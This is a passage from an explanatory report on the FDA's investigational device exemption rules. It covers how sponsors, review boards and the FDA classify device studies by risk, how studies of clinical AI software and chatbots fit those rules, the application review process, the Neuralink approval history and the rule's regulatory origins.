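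The 2026 revision also created a gray area. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. Easing enforcement does not exclude the software from the legal definition of a device, and the IDE rule's list of exempt investigations does not cover it. A board reviewing a protocol that includes such software would still be wise to ask for a risk determination.

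The guidance gives boards little help with artificial intelligence in particular. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the document does not specifically mention AI, and that the agency issued it without asking for public comment.

### Silent testing and use that steers care

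Once software counts as a device, the risk of a study depends mostly on who sees the output and what they do with it. Suppose a hospital wants to test a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from patients' vital signs. The hospital could begin with a silent test, in which the program runs on live data but nobody treating the patients sees its predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with which patients developed sepsis.

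A silent test closely resembles the later analysis of samples in a drug trial, which the FDA usually considers lower risk. A wrong prediction does not affect the patient. The study may also qualify for the diagnostic exemption, which covers diagnostic devices in general, because the program takes no samples, introduces no energy into the patient and is not yet used to make a diagnosis.

The protocol has to keep the test silent, though. If it requires researchers to phone the ward whenever the program raises an alarm, the predictions affect care. An extra blood test after a false alarm would do little harm, but a doctor who started a strong drug because of the call would be relying on an unconfirmed result.

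The hospital might next show the predictions to doctors, who would still order the usual tests and treat patients as they otherwise would. A false alarm would waste some time, but a missed case is more worrying, because a doctor who has come to trust the program may look less closely at a patient it classifies as safe. If the hospital let a low score delay antibiotics, a single false negative could be fatal, and the study would be significant-risk. For laboratory tests, the FDA requires approval before a nonsignificant-risk use becomes a significant-risk one, and the same rule would apply to the hospital when it moved from one design to the next.

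Chatbots built on generative models are harder to assess because they can give a subject almost any advice. A laboratory test may have only two results, and a reviewer can work out the consequences of each. A board cannot list every reply a chatbot might give, so it has to consider the worst one that the subject might plausibly act on.

A chatbot that coaches healthy adults on sleep might mistakenly suggest a useless bedtime routine. One that counsels people with severe depression might encourage suicide or fail to notice that someone is in danger. The sponsor could exclude people at high risk or have a clinician read each reply before the patient does. A board can reasonably count these measures because they change what happens after an error. If the board followed the FDA's approach to laboratory tests, it would give less weight to evidence that the chatbot seldom makes such mistakes, because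 that evidence concerns only how likely the harm is.

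## Who decides, and what happens after each answer?

The FDA can overrule the sponsor's and the IRB's classification of a device study, but many studies never reach the agency. Suppose the maker of the inflatable leg cuff now wants to test it at three hospitals as a treatment for swelling in patients who had knee surgery a week earlier. This is a close case because a few of the patients will have an unnoticed clot in a leg vein, which the cuff could push toward the lungs. The company plans to scan each patient's leg beforehand and leave out anyone with a clot, so it considers the study nonsignificant-risk.

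### The sponsor's explanation

The rule in the eCFR does not set a form or length for the "brief explanation" that the company must give the IRB, specify what evidence it should contain, or require the company to send it to the FDA. The company must keep the explanation on file, along with the device's name and intended use, the study's objectives, the names and addresses of the investigators and boards, and a statement of how far the company will follow good manufacturing practice. It must keep these records in one place, where FDA inspectors can read and copy them.

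FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2019) estimated that an IDE application takes 80 hours of paperwork, compared with six for the records of a nonsignificant-risk study. Those hours exclude the wait for an answer and any further testing the agency might request. A sponsor with a close case therefore has a reason to prefer the nonsignificant-risk answer, although it may have to stop the study partway through if the FDA later disagrees.

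Boards can ask for more than the rule's minimum. Michigan State University's IRB follows a policy, *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Devices*, under which the board should see a description of the device, reports of earlier studies, the investigational plan, the criteria for choosing subjects, and any determination the FDA has made. For the cuff, the plan would matter most because the company's argument depends on the scan.

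### The board's review

At Michigan State, the board makes the risk determination at a convened meeting, before it considers whether to approve the research. The minutes must give the board's reason for its decision and list the documents it considered.

A board reviewing the cuff might ask how often the scan misses a clot and what happens if a clot forms later, since patients would wear the cuff every day for two weeks after a single scan. If the company adds a second scan, the board could reasonably accept its classification. If the company has no answer, the board should probably find the study significant-risk.

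Universities describe the board's power in different ways. According to Florida State University's *Investigational Device Determinations*, the board has neither the responsibility nor the authority to determine whether a study needs an IDE. Its role is to ask the researcher whether one is necessary and why. This makes little practical difference, because the board still decides whether a study is significant-risk, and federal law requires an IDE application if it finds that the study is. The Florida State procedure also lets the board impose requirements on a researcher who disagrees with it about the need for an IDE.

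### If the board agrees

If the first hospital's board accepts the classification and approves the study, the company can begin there at once, without waiting for the FDA. For a significant-risk study, the company would have to wait until the FDA approved its application or 30 days passed without an objection. According to FDA's *Sponsor's Responsibilities For Significant Risk Device Investigations* (1995), the company would also have to certify the board's approval to the agency before shipping the device to any investigator.

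The two tracks differ less in how they protect subjects than in who receives information about the study:

| Duty | Significant-risk study | Nonsignificant-risk study |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before starting | FDA and IRB | IRB only |
| Informed consent | Required, with narrow exceptions | Required, with narrow exceptions |
| Monitoring | Sponsor must correct or remove investigators who break the rules, choose qualified monitors and put its monitoring procedures in writing | Sponsor must correct or remove investigators who break the rules |
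| Unanticipated adverse effects | Investigator tells sponsor and IRB; sponsor tells FDA, IRBs and investigators | The same |
| Progress reports, at least yearly | Investigators to sponsor, monitor and IRB; sponsor to IRBs and FDA | Sponsor to IRBs |
| Final report | Sponsor to FDA, IRBs and investigators; investigators to sponsor and IRB | Sponsor to IRBs |
| Sponsor's records | Correspondence, shipments and returns of the device, investigator agreements, adverse effects, complaints | Reasons for the classification and basic facts about the study, adverse effects, complaints |
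| Investigator's records | Correspondence, use of the device, full case histories, departures from the protocol | Consent documents |

Investigators have far fewer duties under the abbreviated requirements. They don't have to record the date and time of each use of the device or explain each departure from the protocol, as they would in a significant-risk study. If a nurse in the cuff study inflated the cuff for an hour instead of ten minutes and the patient came to no harm, the IDE rule would not require the doctor to report it, though the hospital or its board might under their own policies.

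Consent requirements are nearly the same on both tracks. FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), a final rule, lets a board waive or alter consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk and includes safeguards for the subjects. Squeezing a leg soon after surgery probably poses more than minimal risk, so the cuff company should expect to need consent from every patient.

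### Reports that go to the FDA

Five events require the sponsor of a nonsignificant-risk study to contact the FDA after all:

| Event | Sponsor's deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated adverse device effect | 10 working days after first notice of the effect | FDA, all reviewing IRBs, investigators |
| An IRB withdraws its approval | 5 working days after receiving the withdrawal | FDA, all reviewing IRBs, investigators |
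| An investigator uses the device without consent | 5 working days after notice of the use | FDA |
| An IRB finds significant risk where the sponsor proposed nonsignificant risk | 5 working days after learning of the finding | FDA |
| The sponsor asks investigators to return, repair or dispose of devices | 30 working days after the request | FDA, all reviewing IRBs |

An investigator has up to ten working days after learning of an unanticipated adverse effect to tell the sponsor and the board. Once notified, the sponsor has another ten working days to report to the FDA. The FDA may therefore hear of a serious injury four weeks after the doctor did, even if everyone meets the deadlines.

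If a sponsor stops a nonsignificant-risk study because an unanticipated effect poses an unreasonable risk, it cannot resume the study without approval from both the IRB and the FDA. If the study stopped for another reason, IRB approval is enough.

### If the board finds significant risk

If the third hospital's board decides that the scan isn't reliable enough and finds the study significant-risk, it must notify the investigator and, "where appropriate", the sponsor. The company may not begin the study without going through the FDA's IDE application process.

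The rule requires the company, not the board, to report a significant-risk finding to the FDA. FDA's *IDE Reports* confirms that the company has five working days from when it learns of the finding. If the board writes only to the investigator, the five days start when the investigator tells the company.

The report is due only if the board makes a determination. A company that expected an unfavorable decision could presumably withdraw the study before the vote and have nothing to report. It could also change the study, perhaps by recruiting only patients who had surgery months earlier, and present the new version as nonsignificant-risk.

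### Asking the FDA

A sponsor, an investigator or a board can ask the FDA to classify a study. A sponsor does so through a "Study Risk Determination" Q-Submission, a type of request for the agency's feedback, according to the *Guide to Understanding the FDA Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) Process* from NAMSA, a firm that advises device makers. NAMSA suggests this when the sponsor and the board cannot settle the question themselves. The cuff company could also have asked before approaching any hospital, then given the FDA's answer to all three boards.

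The FDA's determination is final. Under Michigan State's policy, the board must still make and document its own determination after the FDA has ruled, but it must agree with the FDA's. The board can still set conditions on the study or refuse to approve it. If the FDA told the company that the cuff study was nonsignificant-risk, a board that remained worried about clots could require a second scan or refuse approval.

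The rule gives a sponsor little room to contest the FDA's classification. It provides a hearing for a sponsor whose application the FDA disapproves, but does not mention one for a sponsor that thinks it should not have needed to apply. That sponsor's practical choices would be to apply, redesign the study or drop it.

### If the FDA disagrees after the study has started

The FDA can notify a sponsor at any time that a study needs an application. It might learn of the cuff study from an adverse-effect report, a complaint or an inspection of the company's records. After the notice, the study no longer counts as having an approved IDE under the rule, and the company would have to stop using the cuff on patients until the FDA approved an application. The rule has no instructions for patients already in treatment.

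The study's legal status in the weeks before the notice is less clear. The rule treats a study of "a device other than a significant risk device" as having an approved application if it meets the abbreviated requirements. Read literally, this does not cover a study that was significant-risk all along, even if the company and the board both believed otherwise. On that reading, the company would have been shipping an unapproved device without an exemption from the first day.

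A more forgiving reading would emphasize that the approval lasts "unless FDA has notified a sponsor" that it must apply. Those words would have little purpose if a wrong classification had already left the study without an approved IDE. The rule's text does not settle which reading is right. A sponsor can protect itself by carefully documenting its reasons, since that record would be its best evidence of good faith.

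The FDA may also find a board's review inadequate. The sponsor can then apply directly to the agency, but must submit the complete investigational plan, whereas other applicants can submit a summary.

### If boards at different hospitals disagree

When a study has several sites, each hospital's IRB may review it separately. The boards at the first two hospitals could agree that the cuff company's study is nonsignificant risk while the third disagrees.

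The company must report the third board's finding to the FDA, but the rule does not expressly require it to tell the other two boards. The duty to notify every board applies when a board withdraws an approval, and the third board never gave one. If the first board asked the company whether any other board had disagreed, the company would have to answer accurately.

Another section of the rule requires sponsors to promptly tell every reviewing board about significant new information, which would seem to include the third board's finding. But that section is not among the abbreviated requirements, so the company could argue that it does not apply to a nonsignificant-risk study. The argument is weak because the boards disagree about whether the study is nonsignificant-risk.

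It is also unclear whether the first two hospitals may go ahead. Under the rule, after a finding of significant risk, the sponsor may not begin "the investigation" except through the FDA. Elsewhere, the rule uses "a part of an investigation" for the work at one facility. This difference suggests that one board's finding holds up the whole study. The word "begin" makes the rule less clear for hospitals that have already started. The company's safest course is to pause everywhere and ask the FDA, whose answer applies to all the sites.

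Sponsors can avoid such conflicts by using one board for all the hospitals, but that removes some of the protection against error. If each board had a 30 percent chance of noticing that a study is wrongly classified, the chance that at least one of five independent boards would notice is about 83 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because all five would read the same explanation from the same sponsor and might overlook the same problem. But a single dissenting board is enough to bring the study to the FDA, so every additional board adds some chance of correction.

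### If the sponsor is also the investigator

If a surgeon at one of the hospitals designed the cuff and wants to test it on her own patients, she is a sponsor-investigator and has the duties of both roles. According to UCSF's *Investigational Devices*, these include obtaining an IDE if one is required.

The rule's internal checks work poorly when one person is both sponsor and investigator. A company must correct an investigator who ignores the plan or stop supplying the device, but a surgeon who sponsors her own study would have to detect and correct her own mistakes. When a patient has an unexpected complication, she is the sponsor who receives the investigator's report, although she must still report to the board and the FDA. She also writes the explanation of why her study is nonsignificant-risk, and she may have no regulatory staff to question it. The board is then the only independent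 check on the classification before the study begins.

One small advantage is that the surgeon learns of a complication as investigator and sponsor at the same time, so both ten-working-day reporting periods start together. The FDA should hear from her within two weeks, compared with up to four weeks for the company's study.

### Errors in each direction

If a company wrongly classifies a study as significant-risk, it applies to the FDA, which can tell it that the application was unnecessary. The company loses time and money, but someone outside the company and the hospital has reviewed the classification.

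If a company wrongly classifies a dangerous study as nonsignificant-risk and the board agrees, nobody sends the classification to the FDA, and the later steps don't reopen the question unless something goes wrong or someone complains. The FDA does hear when a board overrules a sponsor, but it can't tell from those reports how many mistaken classifications boards accept.

Even an injury may not expose the mistake. An adverse effect counts as unanticipated only if the sponsor's plan did not identify its nature, severity or frequency. If the cuff company's plan predicted one dislodged clot per thousand patients and one patient in a thousand had one, the company would not have to send the FDA a ten-day report. It would have to report three clots among the first 50 patients, because that is far above the predicted rate. A plan that openly predicts clots in the lungs should make a board doubt that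 the study is nonsignificant-risk, which is a partial safeguard. A vaguer plan would be less likely to alarm the board, but the first clot would then probably count as unanticipated.

The FDA may see the study later for other reasons. If the company applies for an IDE to run a larger, significant-risk trial, it must report all earlier clinical testing of the cuff. By then the patients in the first study will already have taken the risk. If the company abandons the cuff, it may never send the agency anything about the study.

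A sponsor who wrongly treats a study as exempt is even less likely to be corrected. Michigan State, for example, does not require its board to classify an exempt study, and the IDE rule's requirement to report adverse effects does not apply. The board may still notice a danger when it reviews the research.

A board can also be too cautious. If it wrongly finds a harmless device significant-risk, the researcher might give up the study instead of preparing an application, and the FDA might not notice the loss. The agency would learn of the finding from the required report, but the rule does not require it to review the finding or reply. The error does not expose any subject to an unexamined danger, but the lost study could have helped future patients.

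In its 2019 notice, the FDA estimated 229 IDE applications a year and 356 sponsors keeping records for nonsignificant-risk studies, so roughly three in five of these studies would be on the lighter track. The agency can count the applications because it receives them, but it isn't told about most nonsignificant-risk studies, and it did not explain in the notice how it arrived at 356.

FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2022) repeated the figure of 229 applications and combined the recordkeepers into a total of 1,249. That is only ten more than the sum of the three separate lines in the 2019 notice, so the FDA probably carried forward the earlier estimate of 356. PolicyRisk's *FDA Wants Your Thoughts on Medical Device Paperwork*, a summary of the agency's 2026 notice, gives a figure of 288 applications a year. The 2022 notice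 also lists one report a year to the FDA on nonsignificant-risk studies, but this is more likely a placeholder than a count, because the notice uses the same figure for waiver requests and for treatment IDEs.

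## What does the FDA check before a significant-risk study?

Once the sponsor, a review board or the FDA classifies a study as significant-risk, the sponsor must submit an application to the FDA. The leg-cuff company, for example, would have to apply if it decided to go ahead with its study of the cuff as a tourniquet for conscious emergency patients.

### What the company must send

The rule in eCFR requires the company's application to report all earlier laboratory, animal and clinical testing of the cuff, in enough detail to justify trying it on these patients. The company must attach copies of all adverse information, published or unpublished, and summarize any other unpublished information that it has or could reasonably obtain. For example, if a pig study showed muscle damage after 90 minutes of pressure, the company should send the FDA a copy of the findings. A summary would be enough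 for an unpublished study that went well. If a laboratory broke the rules on good practice, the company must still report the study's results and explain the lapse.

The second large component is the investigational plan. It gives the study's purpose and length, the protocol, an argument that the protocol is scientifically sound, the monitoring procedures, and a description of the device, including any changes the company expects to make during the study. It also contains a risk analysis, which must cover "all increased risks" to subjects, explain how the company will minimize them, and describe the patients by number, age, sex and condition.

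The word "increased" presumably lets the company compare the cuff's risks with those of the tourniquets already on ambulances, which it could not do when classifying the study. A patient who would otherwise get one of those tourniquets takes on only the difference in risk.

The company must also describe how it makes, packs and stores the cuff, so that someone familiar with good manufacturing practice can judge its quality control. The FDA asks for this even though an IDE exempts the company from most manufacturing rules. The rest of the file includes the labeling, every form and leaflet subjects will see before consenting, the agreement investigators sign, and a list of the boards reviewing the study and any decisions they have made so far. If the company plans to charge for the cuff, it must state the price and explain why charging does not amount to selling it commercially.

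### The 30-day clock

The FDA has 30 days from the date it receives the application to make a decision. If it neither decides in that time nor tells the sponsor that the study may not begin, the application counts as approved (FDA, 2014). The sponsor still needs an IRB's approval, which can come before or after the FDA's.

Silence from the FDA does not count as approval for a study of a banned device or for emergency research without informed consent, such as a trial of the cuff on unconscious patients. A sponsor of such emergency research must file a separate application and wait for written authorization.

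The 30-day review of an IDE application is short by the FDA's standards. The agency's review-time goals for submissions covered by its user-fee program range from 60 to 320 days, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Premarket approvals took nearly 599 days on average in the first half of 2026, up from about 402 a year earlier, MedTech Dive (2026) reported from an analysis by the financial firm BTIG, which attributed the rise to a few outliers. The comparison makes the IDE process look somewhat faster than it is, because the 30 days cover only one round of review. If the FDA refuses an application, the sponsor has no deadline for replying, and each reply starts another 30 days, so the first patient may enroll long after the first application.

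Applications for new IDEs are also a small part of the work. The FDA recently estimated that it receives 288 a year, or roughly one in 75 of the 21,780 submissions of all kinds that its device center received in 2025. After that year, the center was reporting on the effects of deep staff cuts, according to MedTech Dive. Delay is still dangerous because IDEs are approved by default, so a study can start if reviewers fall behind, whereas a device stays off the market while its marketing application is delayed. Reviewers can prevent a study from starting by refusing the application, or telling the sponsor not to begin, before the time runs out.

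### Approval, conditions and stages

The FDA has more choices than yes and no:

| Decision | Can the sponsor enroll subjects? | What the sponsor must do next |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes, up to the number of subjects and sites in the FDA's letter | Nothing further before enrolling, apart from IRB approval |
| Approval with conditions | Yes, within the same kind of limits | Answer the FDA's remaining points within 45 days |
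| Staged approval, with or without conditions | Yes, but only part of the planned group | Supply further data, then ask to expand |
| Disapproval | No | Amend the application, as many times as it takes |

The FDA approves a study with conditions when the remaining problems can wait until after it begins, such as a minor clarification or a follow-up examination that no subject will reach for months. But the sponsor must correct errors in the consent form before enrolling anyone, although the FDA can check the new wording afterwards if the errors are minor. The agency used to call this "conditional approval" and changed the name to make clear that the study can begin.

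If the sponsor doesn't answer, or its answer raises new doubts about safety, the FDA can put the study on clinical hold. Congress added this power to the statute in 2012. During a hold, the sponsor cannot enroll new subjects, but those already in the study should continue to receive monitoring and treatment.

Staged approval limits how many people face a risk that the FDA does not yet fully understand. In a trial of 300 people, for example, the agency might want to see a week of safety data from the first 30. It suggests initially approving 50 participants, so that enrollment can continue while reviewers read the data.

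In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company applies to test a permanent implant on 300 people at ten sites. The FDA refuses because the company has not adequately tested one way the implant might fail, and because the protocol would admit people with severe kidney disease, for whom the trial's imaging is dangerous. The company does more testing and excludes those patients. The FDA then allows 50 subjects at five sites while longer durability tests continue. Two months later, with 37 people enrolled, the company submits good results and the FDA lets it enroll the full 300.

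### Grounds for refusal

The rule lets the FDA refuse an application, or withdraw an approval, if:

- the sponsor has broken the rule, another applicable law, or a condition that the FDA or an IRB imposed
- the application contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out required information
- the sponsor does not answer a request for information in time
- there is reason to believe that the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge do not outweigh the risks
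- informed consent is inadequate, the study is scientifically unsound, or there is reason to believe that the device does not work as used
- the study is otherwise unreasonable because of the way investigators will use the device, or because of weak earlier testing, planning, manufacturing or monitoring

When FDA applies these grounds, it takes "risk" to mean mainly probable risk, not any possible risk. Its reviewers also weigh that risk against the benefits, which are not part of the significant-risk determination, so a study can clearly be significant-risk and still be easy to approve.

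The scientific standard is modest. The FDA considers a study unsound if it does not address a reasonable scientific question or does not collect data relevant to that question. The evidence of benefit it wants depends on the device's risk and the available alternatives. For a low-risk device, a plausible explanation of how it could help may be enough. If the device is riskier and doctors already have alternatives, the FDA generally wants some initial evidence that it is likely to help. Since tourniquets already exist, the cuff company would probably need to show that the cuff stops bleeding in animals. If no alternative exists and no laboratory model can show whether the device helps, the FDA may allow a small study without that evidence.

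If the FDA refuses an application, it must give a complete statement of its reasons and offer a hearing. If it asks for more information or changes to the plan, the sponsor can treat that request as a refusal and ask for a hearing. The FDA normally offers a hearing before withdrawing an approval, unless it finds that continuing the tests would pose an unreasonable risk to public health.

### Trials that cannot support a marketing application

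The FDA cannot disapprove an application on the grounds that the study may not support the device's clearance or approval, that it may not meet a data requirement for either, or that the sponsor may need another study. Congress imposed this limit in the 2012 law that also created the clinical hold, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

Instead, the FDA gives its opinion and lets the sponsor decide. In its decision letter for a pivotal study, which is meant to provide the main evidence for a marketing application, the FDA states whether it thinks the design is adequate. If not, it attaches a list of suggested changes, which the sponsor does not have to make. In a variation on the implant example, the company wants to compare its 300 subjects with past patients, but the FDA believes the study needs a randomized control group. The company ignores the advice. The FDA tells it in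 successive letters that the trial is unlikely to support a marketing application, but still approves the trial.

There are good reasons for the limit. A sponsor may want a study for a purpose other than a US marketing application, such as improving a design, and a company that runs a weak trial wastes its own money. But the subjects bear the physical risk, and part of the justification for exposing them to it is that somebody will learn something. The 2012 law still lets the FDA weigh risks against "the importance of the knowledge to be gained", so reviewers could in principle find a trial too badly designed to produce enough knowledge to justify the danger. However, that finding would be close to the reason Congress has ruled out, and the agency's modest definition of scientific soundness suggests that it would use the power sparingly.

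The FDA sends its opinion of the study design to the sponsor in a letter. The letter would help a review board decide whether the study is worth the risk, but a board that approved the protocol before the FDA replied might never think to ask for it. The sponsor's duty to pass on significant new information seems to cover an FDA opinion that the trial is unlikely to achieve its purpose.

### Early feasibility studies

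A feasibility study helps a company decide whether and how to continue developing a device, and is not meant to provide the main evidence for marketing. An early feasibility study takes place at the start of development, often before the design is final and with only a few subjects, and may include the first use of the device in a person. The FDA has separate guidance for early feasibility studies.

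Review is difficult because a company may have learned most of what it can from animal and bench tests while important questions about the human body remain open. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA describes how it might handle a 30-person feasibility study of a permanent implant. The company has enough data for a small, closely monitored study, but the effects of leaving the implant in the body for years are unknown. The FDA approves the study on the condition that the company add a missing risk to the consent form. It warns that longer animal tests will probably be necessary before a large trial, but does not require them before this study.

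A staged pivotal trial also begins with a few subjects, but according to the FDA, a separate feasibility study makes more sense if early results are likely to make the company change the device or the outcomes it measures. After such changes, the first and later subjects would in effect have been in different trials, and combining their data would be hard to defend. A feasibility study lets the company make the changes before the pivotal trial.

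### Changes the sponsor can make on its own judgment

Sponsors often want to modify a device or protocol while a study is running. They generally must get the FDA's approval first, through a supplemental application. But a 1997 law lets them make certain changes without approval if they decide, as they do with the risk determination, that the changes meet the legal criteria. They must then notify the FDA within five working days.

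For a change to the device or its manufacture, the criteria are that the change responds to information gathered during the study and is not a significant change in the design or basic principles of operation. For a change to the protocol, it must not affect any of the following:

- the validity of the data, or the balance of risk and benefit on which the FDA relied in approving the protocol
- the scientific soundness of the plan
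- the rights, safety or welfare of the subjects

The sponsor needs "credible information" to support its conclusion. For a device change, this can be design testing, animal tests, published research or data from the trial itself. For a protocol change, it is the sponsor's own documentation, supported by material such as published research or a recommendation from the investigators.

A rule proposed in July 1998, FDA's *Medical Devices; Investigational Device Exemptions* (1998), would have required the sponsor's analysis of a protocol change to have backing from the IRB chair, the trial's data safety monitoring board (a committee that reviews results as they accumulate) or, for some changes, published literature. Several commenters objected that this would be slow and expensive, and that the statute gave the decision to the sponsor. The final rule in November 1998, FDA's *Medical Devices;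 Investigational Device Exemptions* (1998), dropped the requirement. The agency agreed that it could be more burdensome than Congress intended, and that the law made the sponsor responsible for the initial decision.

The final rule was stricter than the proposal on another point. The FDA had first suggested that a sponsor could add subjects or sites without approval, but it concluded on reflection that expanding a study affects the rights, safety and welfare of subjects. The two documents give examples on each side of the line:

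| Sponsor can make the change and notify the FDA | Sponsor needs the FDA's approval first |
|---|---|
| Following subjects for longer | Changing the primary endpoint, the main outcome by which the trial will judge the device |
| Taking measurements more often | Changing the type of control group |
| Adjusting the entry criteria to define the target patients better | Adding subjects or sites |
| Changing the width of a catheter's channel, if testing shows the intended flow and no new type of risk | Making a catheter from latex instead of polyvinylchloride, because some patients may be sensitive to latex |

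The left-hand examples still depend on the sponsor's analysis. A longer follow-up that required repeated X-rays, for instance, would probably affect the subjects' safety.

If nurses in the cuff study reported that the strap slipped on wet skin, the company could fit a rougher strap, check that it doesn't damage the skin, and send the FDA a notice. If the company replaced the hand pump with one that set the pressure automatically, it would need approval, even if the automatic pump were safer, because the FDA considers every change to a device's basic principles of operation significant. One commenter on the proposal seemed to suggest that changes intended to improve safety or effectiveness should not need review. The FDA replied that manufacturers make most modifications in the belief that they are improvements.

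The sponsor decides whether a change needs approval and, as with the risk determination, benefits from a particular answer. If it decides that it can change a strap without approval, it avoids a review of up to 30 days. But the FDA already has a file on the study and learns of each change, and the reasons for it, within days. When a sponsor and a board agree that a study is nonsignificant-risk, the FDA isn't told of the decision or the reasons for it.

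The FDA declined to set a deadline for reading the notices and contacts the sponsor only if it has questions. For a device, the five days start when the sponsor distributes the modified version to investigators, so patients may be using it before the FDA has read the notice. The FDA can question the change later if, for example, adverse events cast doubt on it. It also decides whether the resulting data are good enough to support a marketing application, so a sponsor has some reason to ask permission in a close case.

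### Confidentiality and the Neuralink case

The public seldom sees any of this, because the FDA normally keeps even the existence of an IDE confidential. If a company announces its IDE, the contents of the file still stay confidential, although the FDA may release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public is considering a specific pending issue. The FDA must give a subject who has used an investigational device, on request, a copy of any report of adverse effects relating to that use.

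A refusal is therefore likely to become public only if someone discloses it. This happened with Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, which makes a brain implant that lets paralyzed people control a computer. Thin, flexible threads carry the implant's electrodes into the brain. In March 2023 Reuters reported, citing current and former employees, that the FDA had rejected the company's application for a human trial in early 2022. The agency's main concerns reportedly included the implant's lithium battery, the possibility that the threads would move to other parts of the brain, and whether a surgeon could remove the device without damaging tissue.

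If the report is accurate, these objections concerned the safety of the device, and more testing could answer them. Under its guidance, the FDA can refuse a study until the sponsor fills gaps of this kind. Neuralink announced in May 2023 that the FDA had approved its first human trial, an early feasibility study, and the first participant received an implant in January 2024.

Some of that participant's threads then pulled back from the brain tissue, which reduced the signal. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FDA had allowed a second implant after the company proposed placing some threads deeper. Deeper placement could affect the risk of bleeding or injury, so the company probably could not have made the change on a five-day notice alone. Neuralink said in September 2025 that 12 people worldwide had its implant.

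The public record doesn't show how the company satisfied the FDA between the reported refusal and the approval. It may have produced new data on the battery and the threads, accepted a smaller trial, or persuaded reviewers that their original concerns were overstated. The letters that would settle the question are in a file that the rule keeps confidential.

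## Why did the FDA let sponsors and review boards decide first?

The FDA's first proposal, in August 1976, would have required a full application for every study of a class III device. A revised proposal in May 1978 would have let sponsors make the first decision, but the FDA would still have received at least a short notice of each study that the rule covered. The agency dropped the notice from the final rule in January 1980. The reasons it gave in 1978 are good reasons for letting sponsors classify their own studies, but much weaker reasons for not telling the FDA the result.

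### What Congress asked for

Congress created the exemption in section 520(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, part of the Medical Device Amendments that became law on May 28, 1976. The amendments gave the FDA 120 days to issue rules. Public Citizen (1978), a consumer advocacy group, listed the conditions it thought the agency had no power to drop. The sponsor had to submit an application, keep records, and make reports. It also had to get a review committee's approval, signed agreements from investigators, and, except in extraordinary circumstances, informed consent.

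Other parts of the section let the FDA require less of some studies. The FDA's *Procedures for Investigational Device Exemptions*, the revised proposal of May 1978, noted that the law lets procedures and conditions vary with a study's nature, scope and purpose. Congress also gave a "local institutional review committee" the job of supervising tests. A sponsor could go without one only if none existed or if the FDA found its review inadequate. According to the FDA's *Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations* (1978), this was the first mention of institutional review in the Act. The agency took it to mean that Congress approved of such review as a way to protect subjects while encouraging research.

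Much of the later dispute was about how far the FDA could vary the conditions. The FDA can clearly require a shorter application for a safe study than for a dangerous one. It is less clear that the FDA can require no application at all, because the section covers "any device to be the subject of testing involving human subjects".

### The 1976 proposal drew the line by class

The FDA published its first proposal on August 20, 1976. According to Public Citizen, it would have required sponsors to submit a full application to test any device that then needed premarket approval, which meant all class III devices and their substantial equivalents. Sponsors would not have had to judge the risk of studies of these devices, because the device's class determined whether an application was required. The proposal had no exemption for laboratory tests and covered virtually all custom devices.

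The proposed rule drew 190 comments. Many commenters complained that the FDA had put protecting the public so far ahead of encouraging new devices that it would stifle development. One asked the agency to add optimum scientific freedom for investigators to the rule's stated aims. The FDA declined in 1978 but must have added that aim later, probably in the final rule.

Several commenters wanted the FDA to exempt class I and class II devices as inherently low-risk. Others proposed that it adjust the requirements to the risk of the study. The FDA agreed that the requirements should depend on risk, but it did not adopt any of these proposals in full.

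### The sponsor's decision enters in May 1978

The May 1978 proposal sorted studies by two questions. One was whether the device was "vital". This covered devices that support life, surgical implants, diagnostic devices whose data might be vital to a subject's care, and any device whose failure could cause permanent injury. The other was whether the study presented a "substantial risk" or a "low risk" to subjects. The answers determined what the sponsor had to send the FDA, and the final rule of January 1980 changed three of the four outcomes:

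| Type of study | May 1978 proposal | January 1980 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vital device, substantial risk | Full application | Full application |
| Vital device, low risk | Notice, then a 30-day wait | Nothing before starting |
| Nonvital device, substantial risk | Notice, then a 30-day wait | Full application |
| Nonvital device, low risk | Notice, no wait | Nothing before starting |

The comparison is approximate, because the final rule replaced "substantial risk" with "potential for serious risk" and dropped the separate question about vital devices. Parts of the older definition seem to survive in the current test's criteria for implants and life-support devices.

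The 1978 proposal also defined a substantial risk as one that could cause death, disfigurement or permanent injury, keep someone from continuing to work, or require an operation or a longer hospital stay. The least serious harm that qualified was moderate personal discomfort together with a need for extensive outpatient care. The present rule has no such list, so in 1980 sponsors and boards received more authority to classify studies, with less guidance on how to do it.

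Under this proposal, the sponsor would make the "initial determination" on both questions and base its submission on the answers. The review committee and the FDA could each change those answers.

### The FDA's reasons

The FDA's main argument was that the danger of a study depends on how investigators use the device, which cannot be determined from the device's class. The agency therefore could not use a list to decide whether a study posed a significant risk. Someone had to look at the protocol, which the sponsor had written.

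The FDA also wanted to avoid overregulation. It agreed with commenters that requiring sponsors to make a full submission for every study, regardless of risk, was unreasonable. In its August 1978 proposal on review boards, it acknowledged that local review could save the government work too, noting that committee review had spared its parent department from examining grant applications that the applicant's own institution would have rejected.

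The FDA expected sponsors to classify some studies wrongly. It said the notice or application would contain enough information for the review committee or the agency to correct these errors, and that the notice had to let the Commissioner evaluate both the sponsor's and the committee's determinations. The FDA's justification for letting sponsors decide first therefore assumed that it would see those determinations.

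The FDA was more wary of sponsors' judgment elsewhere in the same document. One commenter suggested that a person who uses an investigational device should count as a research subject only if the device puts that person at risk. The FDA refused because adding risk to the definition would create an opportunity to evade the rule. A sponsor could have avoided the rule by declaring that its users faced no risk, and no one would have checked. The proposed classification scheme avoided this problem because a sponsor who chose "low risk" still had to notify the agency.

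### Public Citizen's objections

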